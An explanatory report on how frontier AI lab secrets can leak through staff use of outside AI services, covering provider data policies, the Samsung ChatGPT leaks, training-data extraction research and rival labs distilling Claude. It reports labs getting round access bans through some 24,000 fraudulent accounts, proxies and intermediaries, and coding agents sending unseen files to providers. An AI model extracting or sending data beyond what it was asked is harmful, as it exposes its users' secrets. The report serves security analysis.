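# Staff use of outside AI services as a leak path for frontier lab secrets

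## What staff can reveal to an outside AI service, and who can see it

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their researchers use AI tools in their daily work, and so do officials who oversee the labs. Some of these tools are outside AI services, which are chatbots, coding agents or model interfaces run by an organisation other than the user's employer. That organisation, the provider, receives every prompt (the text and files a user sends) because its computers produce the answer. An engineer who asks about a bug therefore sends the buggy code to another company. That company is just a supplier to most businesses, but it may be a direct competitor of a frontier lab, with the researchers and computers to use what it receives.

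### Four kinds of secret

Model weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a full copy can run it. Staff have little reason to put weights in a prompt, but they might share a few while debugging. For example, an engineer might convert a model to a more compact number format, get nonsense from one layer, and paste a few hundred of that layer's values into a chatbot to ask what went wrong. The provider would then have a tiny fraction of the weights, too little to run the model, and the layer's dimensions, which reveal a little about the model's design.

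Algorithmic insights are unpublished ideas about how to build, train or run models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, defines them as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system. This includes techniques for the main training run, for refining a model afterwards and for running it cheaply. A researcher might tell a chatbot that training stays stable only if the team lowers the learning rate for one group of layers partway through, and ask why that would help. The researcher has then revealed the technique and the fact that it works, whether or not the answer is any good.

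Evaluation results are the scores and transcripts from testing a model, including tests for dangerous abilities. Human grading is slow, so researchers often have one model grade another's answers, which means sending the grading model material in bulk. Suppose a team sends 5,000 answers from an unreleased model, with the questions and a scoring guide, to a rival's model for grading. The rival then has enough to estimate how good the unreleased model is. If the transcripts include the model's worked reasoning, the rival could also use them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

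Security details, such as network layouts, access rules, passwords and unfixed flaws, show how the lab protects its other secrets. An administrator trying to work out why a program lacks permission to read the storage system for model weights might paste the full access policy into a prompt. Anyone who reads that prompt learns where the weights are stored and which accounts can access them.

### The path of one prompt

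Suppose a researcher at one lab selects a rival lab's model in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and types in a question.

Some tools keep a copy of the user's sessions on the laptop. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stores session transcripts on the user's machine as plain text for 30 days by default so that users can resume their work. Anyone who gets into the laptop can read them.

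The company that makes the code editor can also see what staff send. Cursor warns in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* that requests go through its own servers even when customers supply their own access key for a model, because it assembles the final prompt there. That prompt usually contains more than the question. It can include recently viewed files, the earlier conversation and pieces of code that seem relevant, according to Cursor's security page, *安全性*. Cursor lists eleven hosting and model services that see customers' code, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It may also send background and summarising tasks to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google whichever provider the user selected, though never to a model the customer has blocked. So a researcher whose security team has approved one rival's model may also be sending code to a second rival.

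Cursor's contracts bar these model providers from storing or training on the code of customers who turn on its "Privacy Mode". Zed, another code editor, has similar agreements, but its *AI Privacy* lists exceptions for certain models whose providers keep data for safety reasons.

OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* promises encryption both in transit and in storage, which is standard. This encryption keeps outsiders from reading a prompt, but the provider still has access because its machines have to decrypt the prompt before a model can process it.

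Software also checks the traffic for misuse. On OpenAI's API, the interface through which customers' programs call its models, the logs from these checks can include prompts, answers and the results of automatic classifiers. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. Files and evaluation sets that customers upload stay until someone deletes them. Some customers negotiate zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and answers after processing. But Cursor warns that even under its own no-storage agreements, a provider may keep a prompt that triggers an abuse detector.

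That exception probably matters more to frontier labs than to most customers. When a team tests whether a model can help with hacking or making pathogens, its prompts look like misuse. The team's most sensitive evaluation work may therefore be the most likely to reach a human reviewer.

Whether a person reads a prompt depends on the provider and the type of account. For its consumer services, OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors open users' content for four purposes: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models if the user has not opted out. It says it logs every access. Anthropic tells consumer users that its employees cannot read their conversations by default, except when users agree to share feedback or when it needs to enforce its usage policy. Human reviewers, some of them contractors, read a subset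 of chats with the consumer version of Google's Gemini assistant, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

Google disconnects chats from the user's account before contractors see them. Anthropic likewise removes the user's ID before anyone reviews a conversation for model improvement, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. This leaves de-identified data, meaning content without names or account details. De-identification helps someone who has confided a medical problem but does much less for a lab, because a training trick is just as useful to a reader who doesn't know whose it is. Google tells Gemini users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, OpenAI gives its consumer users much the same warning, and Anthropic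 advises care with confidential business documents.

Finally, the provider may use the conversation to train its next model. The type of account matters most at this stage.

### Consumer and business accounts

A consumer account is one that an individual opens, free or paid. A business account comes with a contract between the provider and an employer, and programs that call a model through an API usually run on business terms too. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes the usual policy. OpenAI may train on what people type into personal accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, unless they opt out, but it does not train on business content unless the organisation opts in. Anthropic's policy is nearly the same. It trains on consumer chats and coding sessions when the user's model-improvement setting is on, and does not train on commercial content unless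 the customer chooses to provide it for training.

The default protections have exceptions, and a user can trigger some of them with one click. If a consumer has opted out of training at OpenAI but presses the thumbs-down button on a poor answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. In Claude Code, the command for reporting a problem sends Anthropic the full conversation history, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. The ordinary ChatGPT opt-out does not change Codex's separate control for training on a user's full working environment. Anthropic may also use consumer conversations that its safety systems flag to train models for its safeguards team, whatever the user's setting, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

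A business account restricts what the provider may do with a prompt. But with or without one, the provider receives the same text, and its staff can read it in some circumstances.

A business account also protects only the people who use it. In May 2025, Axios' *Secret chatbot use causes workplace rifts* reported a survey by the software company Ivanti in which 42% of office workers used generative AI at work, and a third of those kept it secret. Axios also cited a finding by the security firm Prompt Security that 65% of employees who used ChatGPT relied on the free tier. These figures are old, come from companies with security products to sell, and describe office workers in general. Lab researchers may well be more careful or have better tools. Still, an employer that buys business accounts has to deal with personal ones too. Some tools can help. Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance* describes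 a setting that stops staff from logging in to personal accounts on company devices.

### Why coding agents widen the exposure

A coding agent can send the provider material its user doesn't know about, whereas chatbot users mostly know what they have sent because they typed or attached it. The agent reads files, runs commands and edits code by itself, and what it reads goes to the provider as part of the prompt. *Codex CLI and OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide for developers, mentions configuration files, test data, log samples and data used to fill databases. Vaughan is concerned with personal information, but trade secrets in those files would reach the provider the same way.

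If a researcher types 60 characters asking why a test fails, and an AI agent opens ten files of 20 kilobytes each to find out, the provider receives about 200,000 bytes, more than 3,000 times what the researcher typed. In a lab, one of those files might set the learning rates and layer sizes for a training run, another might record an unreleased model's scores, and a deployment script might contain server names or a password. The researcher would then have disclosed algorithmic insights, evaluation results and security details, possibly without noticing.

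Cursor sends code to its servers as the user types, without any request, so that it can suggest the next few words. By default it also indexes the project: it scans the open folder, uploads the files in pieces, and checks for changed files every ten minutes. Cursor says it then discards the plain code and keeps only embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what each piece of code means. In its data-governance guide, the company says nobody can turn embeddings back into source code. But on its security page it concedes that academic researchers have reversed embeddings in some cases, though it thinks the attack would be fairly hard here. It is safer to assume that reversal is sometimes possible. Willison (2025), a software developer who wrote about the indexing system, was immediately reminded of a research paper on this kind of reversal.

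Agents that run in the cloud expose even more, because they need the code on the provider's side. When a user starts a web session of Claude Code, the service clones the whole repository (the project's store of code) to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. Cursor's cloud agents keep encrypted copies of repositories while they work. Codex can also run either in the cloud or on the developer's own computer. In its *Admin Setup*, OpenAI promises business customers zero data retention for the local versions, which run in the command line and the code editor.

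OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes a sandbox that typically confines the local agent to the current workspace, with network access off by default and rules for when the agent must ask permission. This limits what the agent's commands can reach or damage. But files inside the workspace can still go to the model, and at a frontier lab the workspace may be the training code. Users can also list files that an agent should skip. Cursor honours such lists on a best-effort basis, which is reasonable for ordinary code but rather weak protection for a lab's most valuable file.

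### How much fits in a message

Even a careless coding agent is a poor way to lose a whole model. Take a model with one trillion parameters, where each parameter is one of its weights and takes up two bytes:

10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes.

The full set of weights, at 2 terabytes, would fill about 1.95 billion messages of 1,024 bytes, or roughly 170 English words each. At one message a second, sending them would take 62 years, or about 15 years if the weights were compressed to half a byte each. Uploading files would be quicker but would still take 20,000 uploads of 100 megabytes. An employer that failed to notice 2 terabytes going to a chatbot would have a wider security problem than staff use of AI tools.

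An algorithmic insight may fit in a single message. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a few lines of code or a brief conversation can convey some insights, and they see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. Their example of a compact but transformative idea is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Other insights are bulkier, such as a complete custom training pipeline, which can run to tens of thousands of lines. But 50,000 lines at 40 bytes each come to only 2 megabytes, a millionth of the size of the weights, and a coding agent working on that pipeline could plausibly send much of it to the outside service in ordinary use.

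Writers on AI security distinguish the theft of model weights from the theft of algorithmic secrets. In 2024, *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that the weights that really need protecting were still some years off, but that labs were already developing their key algorithmic secrets. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* also treats the two separately, and says that the transfer speed needed to steal weights depends on the model's size.

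Prompts to outside services threaten ideas and details much more than they threaten weights. But a leaked password or access policy could help an intruder steal the weights another way, and a large enough collection of a model's transcripts could let someone copy part of its ability through distillation without access to the weights.

### Received, learned, used

Reports of leaks through AI services tend to run together three events that need separate evidence.

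Material reaches a provider every time someone presses send, under any type of account. This is the easiest of the three to establish, because the employer can often find out for itself, either from an employee's admission or from data-loss prevention software, which detects or blocks sensitive material as it leaves the network.

A lab secret in a prompt can leak when an employee of the provider reads it during a misuse review or finds it by searching stored logs. It can also leak less directly through training, if a model absorbs the idea and later offers it to people who never saw the original conversation. An automatic classifier that scans and clears a prompt does not reveal its contents to anyone. Most prompts probably go unread, but customers have to take the provider's word for this. OpenAI's access logs, for instance, should show who opened a conversation and when, but customers cannot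 normally inspect them.

A rival or a state can profit from a leaked secret, but knowing the secret isn't always enough. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, stolen weights give a thief a working model straight away, whereas a stolen training recipe is worth something only to an organisation with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out, or to someone who can sell it to one. That is a serious obstacle for most thieves, but a competing frontier lab already has all of these resources, so it matters a great deal who the AI provider is. Evaluation results are even easier to use, because a company that knows its rival's unreleased scores can adjust a launch date without training anything.

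Gain is also the hardest event to prove. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some innovations give an advantage for only a few weeks, and other labs may find the same idea on their own. A competitor's release of a model with a similar technique six months after a leak is therefore weak evidence that the leak helped. A real gain can also go undetected. The same researchers imagine a thief who had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback (training models on people's judgements of their answers) before its inventors published it. The thief would have had a way to improve every model built afterwards, but no stolen model, and an outsider would have struggled to trace any one improvement to the theft.

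The events can also involve different people. For example, if hackers working for a state copy a provider's logs, the state can learn and benefit from a prompt that nobody at the provider has read.

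## Samsung's 2023 leaks and the first corporate bans

In March 2023, employees in Samsung Electronics' chip division pasted confidential material into ChatGPT three times in less than three weeks. The case became a standard warning about using chatbots at work. There is good evidence that the material reached OpenAI, but no public evidence that anyone there read it, that a model learned it or that a competitor gained from it.

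### Three incidents in 20 days

Most of what outsiders know about the incidents comes from one article in the magazine The Economist Korea, *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT* (Jeong, 2023). Samsung had blocked ChatGPT on its premises for fear of leaks. On 11 March the chip division lifted its block because it wanted staff to keep up with a technology that depends on chips. It told staff to be careful and not to enter private information. The division that makes phones and home appliances kept its block.

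The first employee hit an error in a program that downloads data from a database of chip-equipment measurements, copied all of the problematic source code into ChatGPT and asked for a fix. A second employee pasted in a complete program for identifying yield and defective equipment, and asked ChatGPT to optimise it. Yield, the share of chips that come out working, largely determines what each chip costs to make, so chipmakers guard it closely. The third had recorded a meeting on a smartphone and wanted minutes. This employee transcribed the recording with Clova, an app from the Korean internet company Naver, and then gave the text to ChatGPT. English-language accounts tend to omit that the meeting had already passed through one outside service before it reached OpenAI.

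Jeong wrote that the code had been entered as training data for an American company. OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on such text, but that doesn't show it trained on these prompts. A Samsung official told Jeong that it was difficult to confirm an internal matter, and the company did not respond to Dark Reading's *Samsung Engineers Feed Sensitive Data to ChatGPT, Sparking Workplace AI Warnings*. The details of the three incidents thus rest on a single news report, which is fairly credible because Jeong quotes from Samsung's internal notice to staff.

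### The cap, the memo and the ban

Samsung first limited each ChatGPT question to 1,024 bytes. It also began investigating the employees involved. In the internal notice, it explained that anything typed into ChatGPT goes to an outside server and that the company cannot get it back. It warned that it might block the service altogether if there was another incident.

The cap makes it tedious to paste in a whole program, because a 20-kilobyte file would take 20 messages. It does little to protect information that fits in one message, such as a yield figure or the main decision from a meeting. It would do just as little for a frontier lab, whose best ideas may be that short.

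Samsung announced the ban in a memo to staff a few weeks later. *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (Kim, 2023) dates the memo to Friday 28 April. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) cites Bloomberg, which dated it to the following Monday, 1 May. The earlier date is probably right, because The Washington Times (2023) also put it in late April and reported that Samsung had confirmed the ban.

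Samsung told staff in the memo that it was temporarily restricting generative AI while it worked out how they could use it safely. They could no longer use ChatGPT, Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing chatbot on computers, tablets or phones at work. Outside work, they were not to enter company information into such tools. Anyone who broke the security rules could lose their job. The company also promised to build its own tools for translating and summarising documents. According to Gordon, the memo mentioned an employee leaking data to a chatbot but gave no specifics. The memo therefore supports the claim that a leak happened, but not the details about measurement code, yield and meeting minutes.

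The memo went to the phone and appliance division, although the leaks had happened in the chip division. The chip division only curtailed its use of the tools, according to company officials whom Kim cites. If Jeong was right that the phone and appliance division had never lifted its block on ChatGPT, the memo mainly extended an existing restriction to more tools and to use outside work. Later articles that describe a complete ban across Samsung seem to simplify this.

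Kim also reports that in a survey Samsung ran in April, 65% of respondents said generative AI tools posed a security risk. The survey was taken just after a well-publicised leak. It shows that staff were worried, but not how many had pasted confidential information into these tools.

### Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan

Amazon acted before Samsung, warning employees in January 2023 not to upload confidential information to services like ChatGPT. Apple followed in May, restricting some employees' use of ChatGPT and of GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft-owned tool that helps write code. Apple was concerned that staff might upload confidential information by accident, according to an internal document obtained by the Wall Street Journal and described in *Apple clamps down on employees using ChatGPT* (Gordon, 2023). JPMorgan reportedly blocked ChatGPT as well. Gordon and Gizmodo's *Oops* both mention the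 bank's decision, but neither gives a reason from the bank.

Of these companies, Apple was in the position most like a frontier lab's, because Copilot came from Microsoft, a direct competitor, and a coding tool must have access to code to be useful.

### The fear that text would resurface

Much of the alarm in 2023 was about providers training models on what employees typed, rather than about hackers or the provider's staff seeing it. CIO Dive, a trade publication, described the fear that a model trained on this text would show it to other users. Dark Reading reported security analysts' stronger view that shared data always ends up as training data and that someone could later retrieve it with the right prompts.

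The first half of that claim was too strong even then. OpenAI had said only that it could use ChatGPT conversations for training, and its API terms already excluded customers' data by default. In late April, about a month after the Samsung incidents, OpenAI announced a setting that would let ChatGPT users keep their conversations out of training. The second half of the claim, that someone could get the text back out, depends on how language models store what they train on.

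A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, across a huge body of text. Each wrong prediction leads to a small change in the weights that makes the right token more likely next time. If a passage appears often enough, the model may assign it an unusually high probability, which researchers call memorisation. Extraction is the narrower case in which a prompt gets the model to produce the memorised passage.

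Extraction is harder than it may sound, because the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model gives the correct token a 90% chance at each of 50 steps:

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or about one success in 200 tries.

A few lines of unusual code can easily be 50 tokens long. If the model has a 50% chance of getting each token right, it will produce the full passage about once in a quadrillion tries.

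Researchers have known for years that training data can be extracted from language models. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 text samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They picked out 1,800 that the model seemed to have memorised and checked them against web pages and, with OpenAI's help, the training data itself. They confirmed 604 as copies, some of which contained people's contact details or pieces of code. Some of the copied strings came from only one document, although they tended to recur many times within it. But the team had no way to extract a particular company's secrets on request.

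### What newer experiments found

Most later tests give the model more help. A researcher takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50 (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026). Someone using this method to look for Samsung's measurement code would already need part of it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports previous estimates that, even with that help, models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. Each estimate is an average for one method, model and dataset. The averages include text that appears all over the web, so they probably overstate the risk for a file that someone pasted once.

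*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) is the experiment that bears most directly on rare text. The team trained language models from scratch on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens and planted passages in the training data, some once and others 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because the team chose at random which passages to repeat, it could separate the effect of repetition from the effect of a passage being easy to predict.

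Wei and colleagues found that memorisation depends on how often a passage appears relative to the size of the training set. A password that appears once is memorised more strongly from a smaller set than from a larger one. Models could also forget a passage from early in training if it did not appear again.

Both findings are mostly reassuring about a single paste. Wei and colleagues note that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the larger Hubble set. A 20-kilobyte program is very roughly 5,000 tokens, or about one part in three billion of Llama 3's training data. But the largest Hubble models have only 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model, and bigger models generally memorise more. The study supports a comparison between rare and frequent text, but a security team can't use it to estimate the chance that ChatGPT would repeat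 a file it had trained on once.

A provider may well use conversations in post-training, the later and much smaller stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Text used at that stage is diluted by less other material, and there is less later training to weaken the model's memory of it. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) suggests that this matters. The researchers prompted open models with the special markers that structure a chat, and many of the outputs matched post-training examples word for word or nearly so. They did not need to know how any example began, but they did need the published training set to tell which outputs were real. An outsider trying this on ChatGPT would get a mixture of real and invented text with no way to tell them apart.

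### When similar text is not a leak

If an engineer at a rival chipmaker asked ChatGPT for a program that reads equipment measurements and got code much like Samsung's, the similarity would not by itself show that the model had leaked Samsung's code. Competent programmers often write similar code for the same job, and a model can produce similar code without having been trained on Samsung's.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this kind of mistake happens. The researchers used a published technique that searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a chosen sentence, and got Llama 2, an older Meta model, to output a famous line by hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same technique also made it output a remark that basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training ended. The model can't have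 memorised Brunson's remark, so producing Gretzky's line doesn't prove memorisation either.

They propose running the same test on comparable text that the model has never seen, and counting only results above that baseline. They tried this on OLMo 2, whose training data is public. Given the start of Wikipedia passages from its training data, the model exactly reproduced the next ten tokens 7.54% of the time. It did so 1.84% of the time for comparable passages outside the training data, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were just good prediction.

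Prediction stops being a plausible explanation when the text is longer and more unusual. Carlini, quoted in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), argues that a model that outputs a sufficiently long and unique passage must have stored it. If ChatGPT printed 50 lines of Samsung's program, including internal variable names, that would be strong evidence that the model had stored the code.

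A model can also memorise text that nobody will ever extract by prompting it. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on passages from books and found that, for some books, a 10⁻²⁷ probability of producing a passage was enough to indicate memorisation. For others the threshold was nearer 10⁻²¹. Even at 10⁻²¹, someone making a billion attempts a second would wait about 30,000 years on average to get the passage once.

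No public report describes Samsung's code or minutes appearing in an answer to another user, but the fear has persisted. In July 2026, 上海保密 ("Shanghai Secrecy Protection"), a Chinese account that gives advice on protecting secrets, retold the Samsung story and warned, without giving an example, that code pasted today might appear in some form in a competitor's answers.

Together, the experiments make it unlikely that a model would repeat, word for word, a file someone pasted once, but they provide much less evidence about whether ideas could leak. A researcher's explanation of a training trick could influence a model's later advice even if the model never repeated a sentence of it, and tests that look for matching text would miss this. For a frontier lab, that possibility is more worrying and harder to test. Samsung's notice raised the concern that the text sat on another company's server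 and Samsung could not retrieve it. That concern applies whether or not models memorise the text.

### How often staff paste in secrets

In 2023 much of the press cited a figure from the security company Cyberhaven. Gizmodo reported that 3.1% of Cyberhaven's customers who used ChatGPT had submitted confidential company data at least once. Cyberhaven also estimated that a company with 100,000 employees could be sharing confidential data with OpenAI hundreds of times a week. Dark Reading's examples included an executive who pasted his company's 2023 strategy document into ChatGPT and had it make slides.

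Cyberhaven sells software that detects and blocks this kind of leak, so it benefits when the problem looks large. Its figures come from monitoring what people pasted, so unlike survey results, they don't depend on anyone admitting to it. But companies that buy such software aren't a random sample, and someone still has to decide what counts as confidential. The figures also date from ChatGPT's first months, before most people used AI at work and before coding agents could send files by themselves.

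As a rough illustration, a rate of 300 incidents a week per 100,000 employees would mean 15 a week at an AI lab with 5,000 staff. The true number could be much higher, because lab staff use these tools constantly, or lower, because many of them can use their own employer's models instead.

Some security specialists doubted from the start that bans would help. Michael Rinehart of Securiti, which sells data-protection tools, told Dark Reading that people may get around a block if the tool is useful enough, and that giving them a safe way to use it may be better. He too had a commercial interest, but Samsung eventually adopted much the same approach.

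### Samsung's policy in 2026

For the next three years, Samsung relied mostly on its own model, Gauss. In April and May 2026 it tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with 2,500 employees, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House*. On 12 June it opened all three to the phone and appliance division. A company official told The Korea Times that Gauss remains in use alongside them because it connects to Samsung's internal systems (*Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*, 2026).

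Reports differ on whether the chip division had adopted outside AI services. The Korea Times wrote that the division had not yet set a schedule for them. But *Business Community Ends 'AI Isolation'* (Song, 2026) reported that it was already using Claude, planned to add ChatGPT in June and expected to have Gemini by the end of the year. Later that month, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex would be available to all Samsung Electronics employees in South Korea, including chip staff, and to the phone and appliance division worldwide. OpenAI lists research and manufacturing among the intended uses.

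So employees in the division that leaked code to OpenAI in 2023 can now use OpenAI's coding agent. The main difference is that Samsung now has business accounts and can control who uses them. OpenAI does not train on data from these accounts by default, which largely addresses the fear that text will resurface. However, OpenAI still receives the material, and the two companies have closer dealings than in 2023 because Samsung is working with OpenAI to supply memory chips for OpenAI's data centres. A chipmaker's yields would interest any large customer negotiating a price.

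Samsung has said it will write detailed policies for different roles and build a security framework to manage the risk, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. It is also hiring people to manage AI security, as Song reported in *We Need ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026). Its rival SK Hynix was still restricting access to outside AI agents in June 2026. SK Hynix's chief executive said the company would bring in outside AI gradually, starting with work unrelated to "national core technologies", South Korea's category for its most sensitive industrial know-how.

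## What Anthropic could see when rival labs used Claude

Frontier labs compete directly with one another, whereas OpenAI does not compete with Samsung in making chips. Anthropic has found rivals among Claude's users several times since 2025. It accused OpenAI and three Chinese labs of breaking its terms, and reportedly cut off access for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

Anthropic almost certainly had some way to identify its users, since it accused these labs. It is less clear how much of the labs' work Anthropic examined, and there is no public evidence that it used any of that work in its own research.

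### OpenAI's tests before GPT-5

Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API on 1 August 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, reports that Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code ahead of the launch. Nulty called this "a direct violation of our terms of service".

Anthropic's commercial terms, as Crouse quotes them, forbid customers to use Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without Anthropic's express approval. They also forbid customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services".

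Taken literally, the first rule covers nearly everything an engineer at a frontier lab does. If an OpenAI engineer asked Claude Code to fix ChatGPT's login page, Claude would be helping to build a competing product, though OpenAI would learn nothing about training models. Training a model on a million of Claude's answers would break the same rule and do Anthropic far more harm. A provider usually has to read the customer's prompts to tell these cases apart, or to tell either from a harmless benchmark, so the rule gives it a legitimate reason to inspect a rival's prompts.

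OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, replied that it was "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems to benchmark progress and improve safety". She called the decision disappointing and pointed out that OpenAI had not restricted Anthropic's access to the OpenAI API, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Anthropic agreed that such testing was standard and said it would keep allowing API access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse understood this exception to include OpenAI, but The Decoder wrote that Anthropic had not clarified whether it did.

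The two companies were partly talking about different things, since Nulty complained about a coding tool and Wong defended tests. According to The Decoder's summary of Wired's reporting, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with OpenAI's own models on coding, creative writing and prompts about self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material.

In a test like this, OpenAI sends questions to Claude, so Anthropic would have copies of the questions and Claude's answers. It could learn from them which abilities OpenAI was measuring just before a launch. It would not see GPT-5's answers unless OpenAI also sent those to Claude, for example to have them graded. If OpenAI's staff ran Claude Code on their own repositories, Anthropic would have received much more, including source code. OpenAI said it had used the API for benchmarking and not to work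 on its own code. Nulty hinted otherwise but gave no examples.

Anthropic did not explain publicly how it found out. It may not have needed to read prompts at first, because a business customer normally has a billing name and company email addresses. The only known consequence was the cutoff. Nothing public shows that Anthropic's researchers studied OpenAI's prompts or changed their own plans because of them.

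Anthropic had already acted on the prospect of a rival gaining access. In June 2025 it withdrew most Claude access from Windsurf, a coding tool, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company, which it never did. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, cited limited computing power and said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

### xAI's engineers in Cursor

xAI's engineers reached Claude through the code editor Cursor until January 2026, when they lost access. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told his team in an email that "we will get a hit on productivity" but that the loss would push xAI to develop its own coding product and models. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding* credits the story to the tech reporter Kylie Robison. According to Storyboard18, Wu attributed the cutoff to a new policy that Anthropic was enforcing against its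 major competitors.

To block xAI without blocking Cursor's other customers, either Anthropic or Cursor had to identify xAI's accounts. It is unclear which did. Cursor would have known its customers from their subscriptions and could have applied the block at Anthropic's request. Even with Cursor's Privacy Mode on, Anthropic would have received xAI's code.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* points out that outsiders learned xAI relied on Cursor only because of the cutoff. Anthropic could probably have known earlier. Knowing that a rival's engineers depend on Claude is commercially useful in itself, because it suggests that the rival's own coding tool is not good enough. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that some xAI staff were using Claude for coding instead of xAI's own model, Grok.

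The Pragmatic Engineer guessed that Anthropic had wanted to prevent distillation, and later reporting gave this some support. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* cited a report in The Information that xAI had spent months training its coding model on Claude's answers. After the cutoff, xAI's engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and an intermediary service, Blackbox AI. The original report, Kay's *How xAI Went From Chasing Anthropic to Powering It*, describes a long "cat-and-mouse game" between the companies. Musk had also admitted in court that xAI "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, which he called industry standard, much as Wong had described benchmarking.

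If the report is right, the cutoff may have left xAI's secrets less protected. An engineer who moves to a personal account still sends prompts to Anthropic, but under consumer terms that may allow training on them. Going through an intermediary lets another company see the code too.

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Any other lab whose staff use the editor now sends code to a company owned by a competitor, whichever model they choose. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes concern inside Cursor even before the purchase closed, though the investigation doesn't establish that SpaceX received or trained on anything confidential.

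OpenAI responded to the purchase by announcing that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would withhold its next model, Astra. It said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's businesses had broken contracts before. OpenAI later reversed the decision under a new deal with SpaceX, which Constantin (2026) reported on 3 December in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*. Grok Build is Cursor's new name. Anthropic now rents a good deal of computing capacity from SpaceX.

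### The people behind 24,000 accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the labs had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs used proxy services that resell access. These services spread requests over many accounts, on Anthropic's API and on other companies' cloud platforms, and replace any account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Across all three campaigns, accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, which would not look strange for a busy developer.

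| Lab | Exchanges | What it sought from Claude | How Anthropic says it identified the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and uncontroversial versions of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision and agents that operate a computer | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
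| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and tool use | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing checked against its public product roadmap |

DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, yet Anthropic says it traced the accounts to individual researchers at the lab. It did not name them or specify which metadata it used to identify them. Something such as an email address that a researcher had also used on a public coding site would be enough. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people and behaviour on their own platforms and could confirm Anthropic's findings.

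Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic says this gave it "unprecedented visibility" into the process, from generating the data to launching the model. MiniMax had a public roadmap, so the coming release may not have been much of a secret, but Anthropic could also see which abilities MiniMax was trying to improve and how much it was relying on Claude to do so. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, it watched MiniMax move nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

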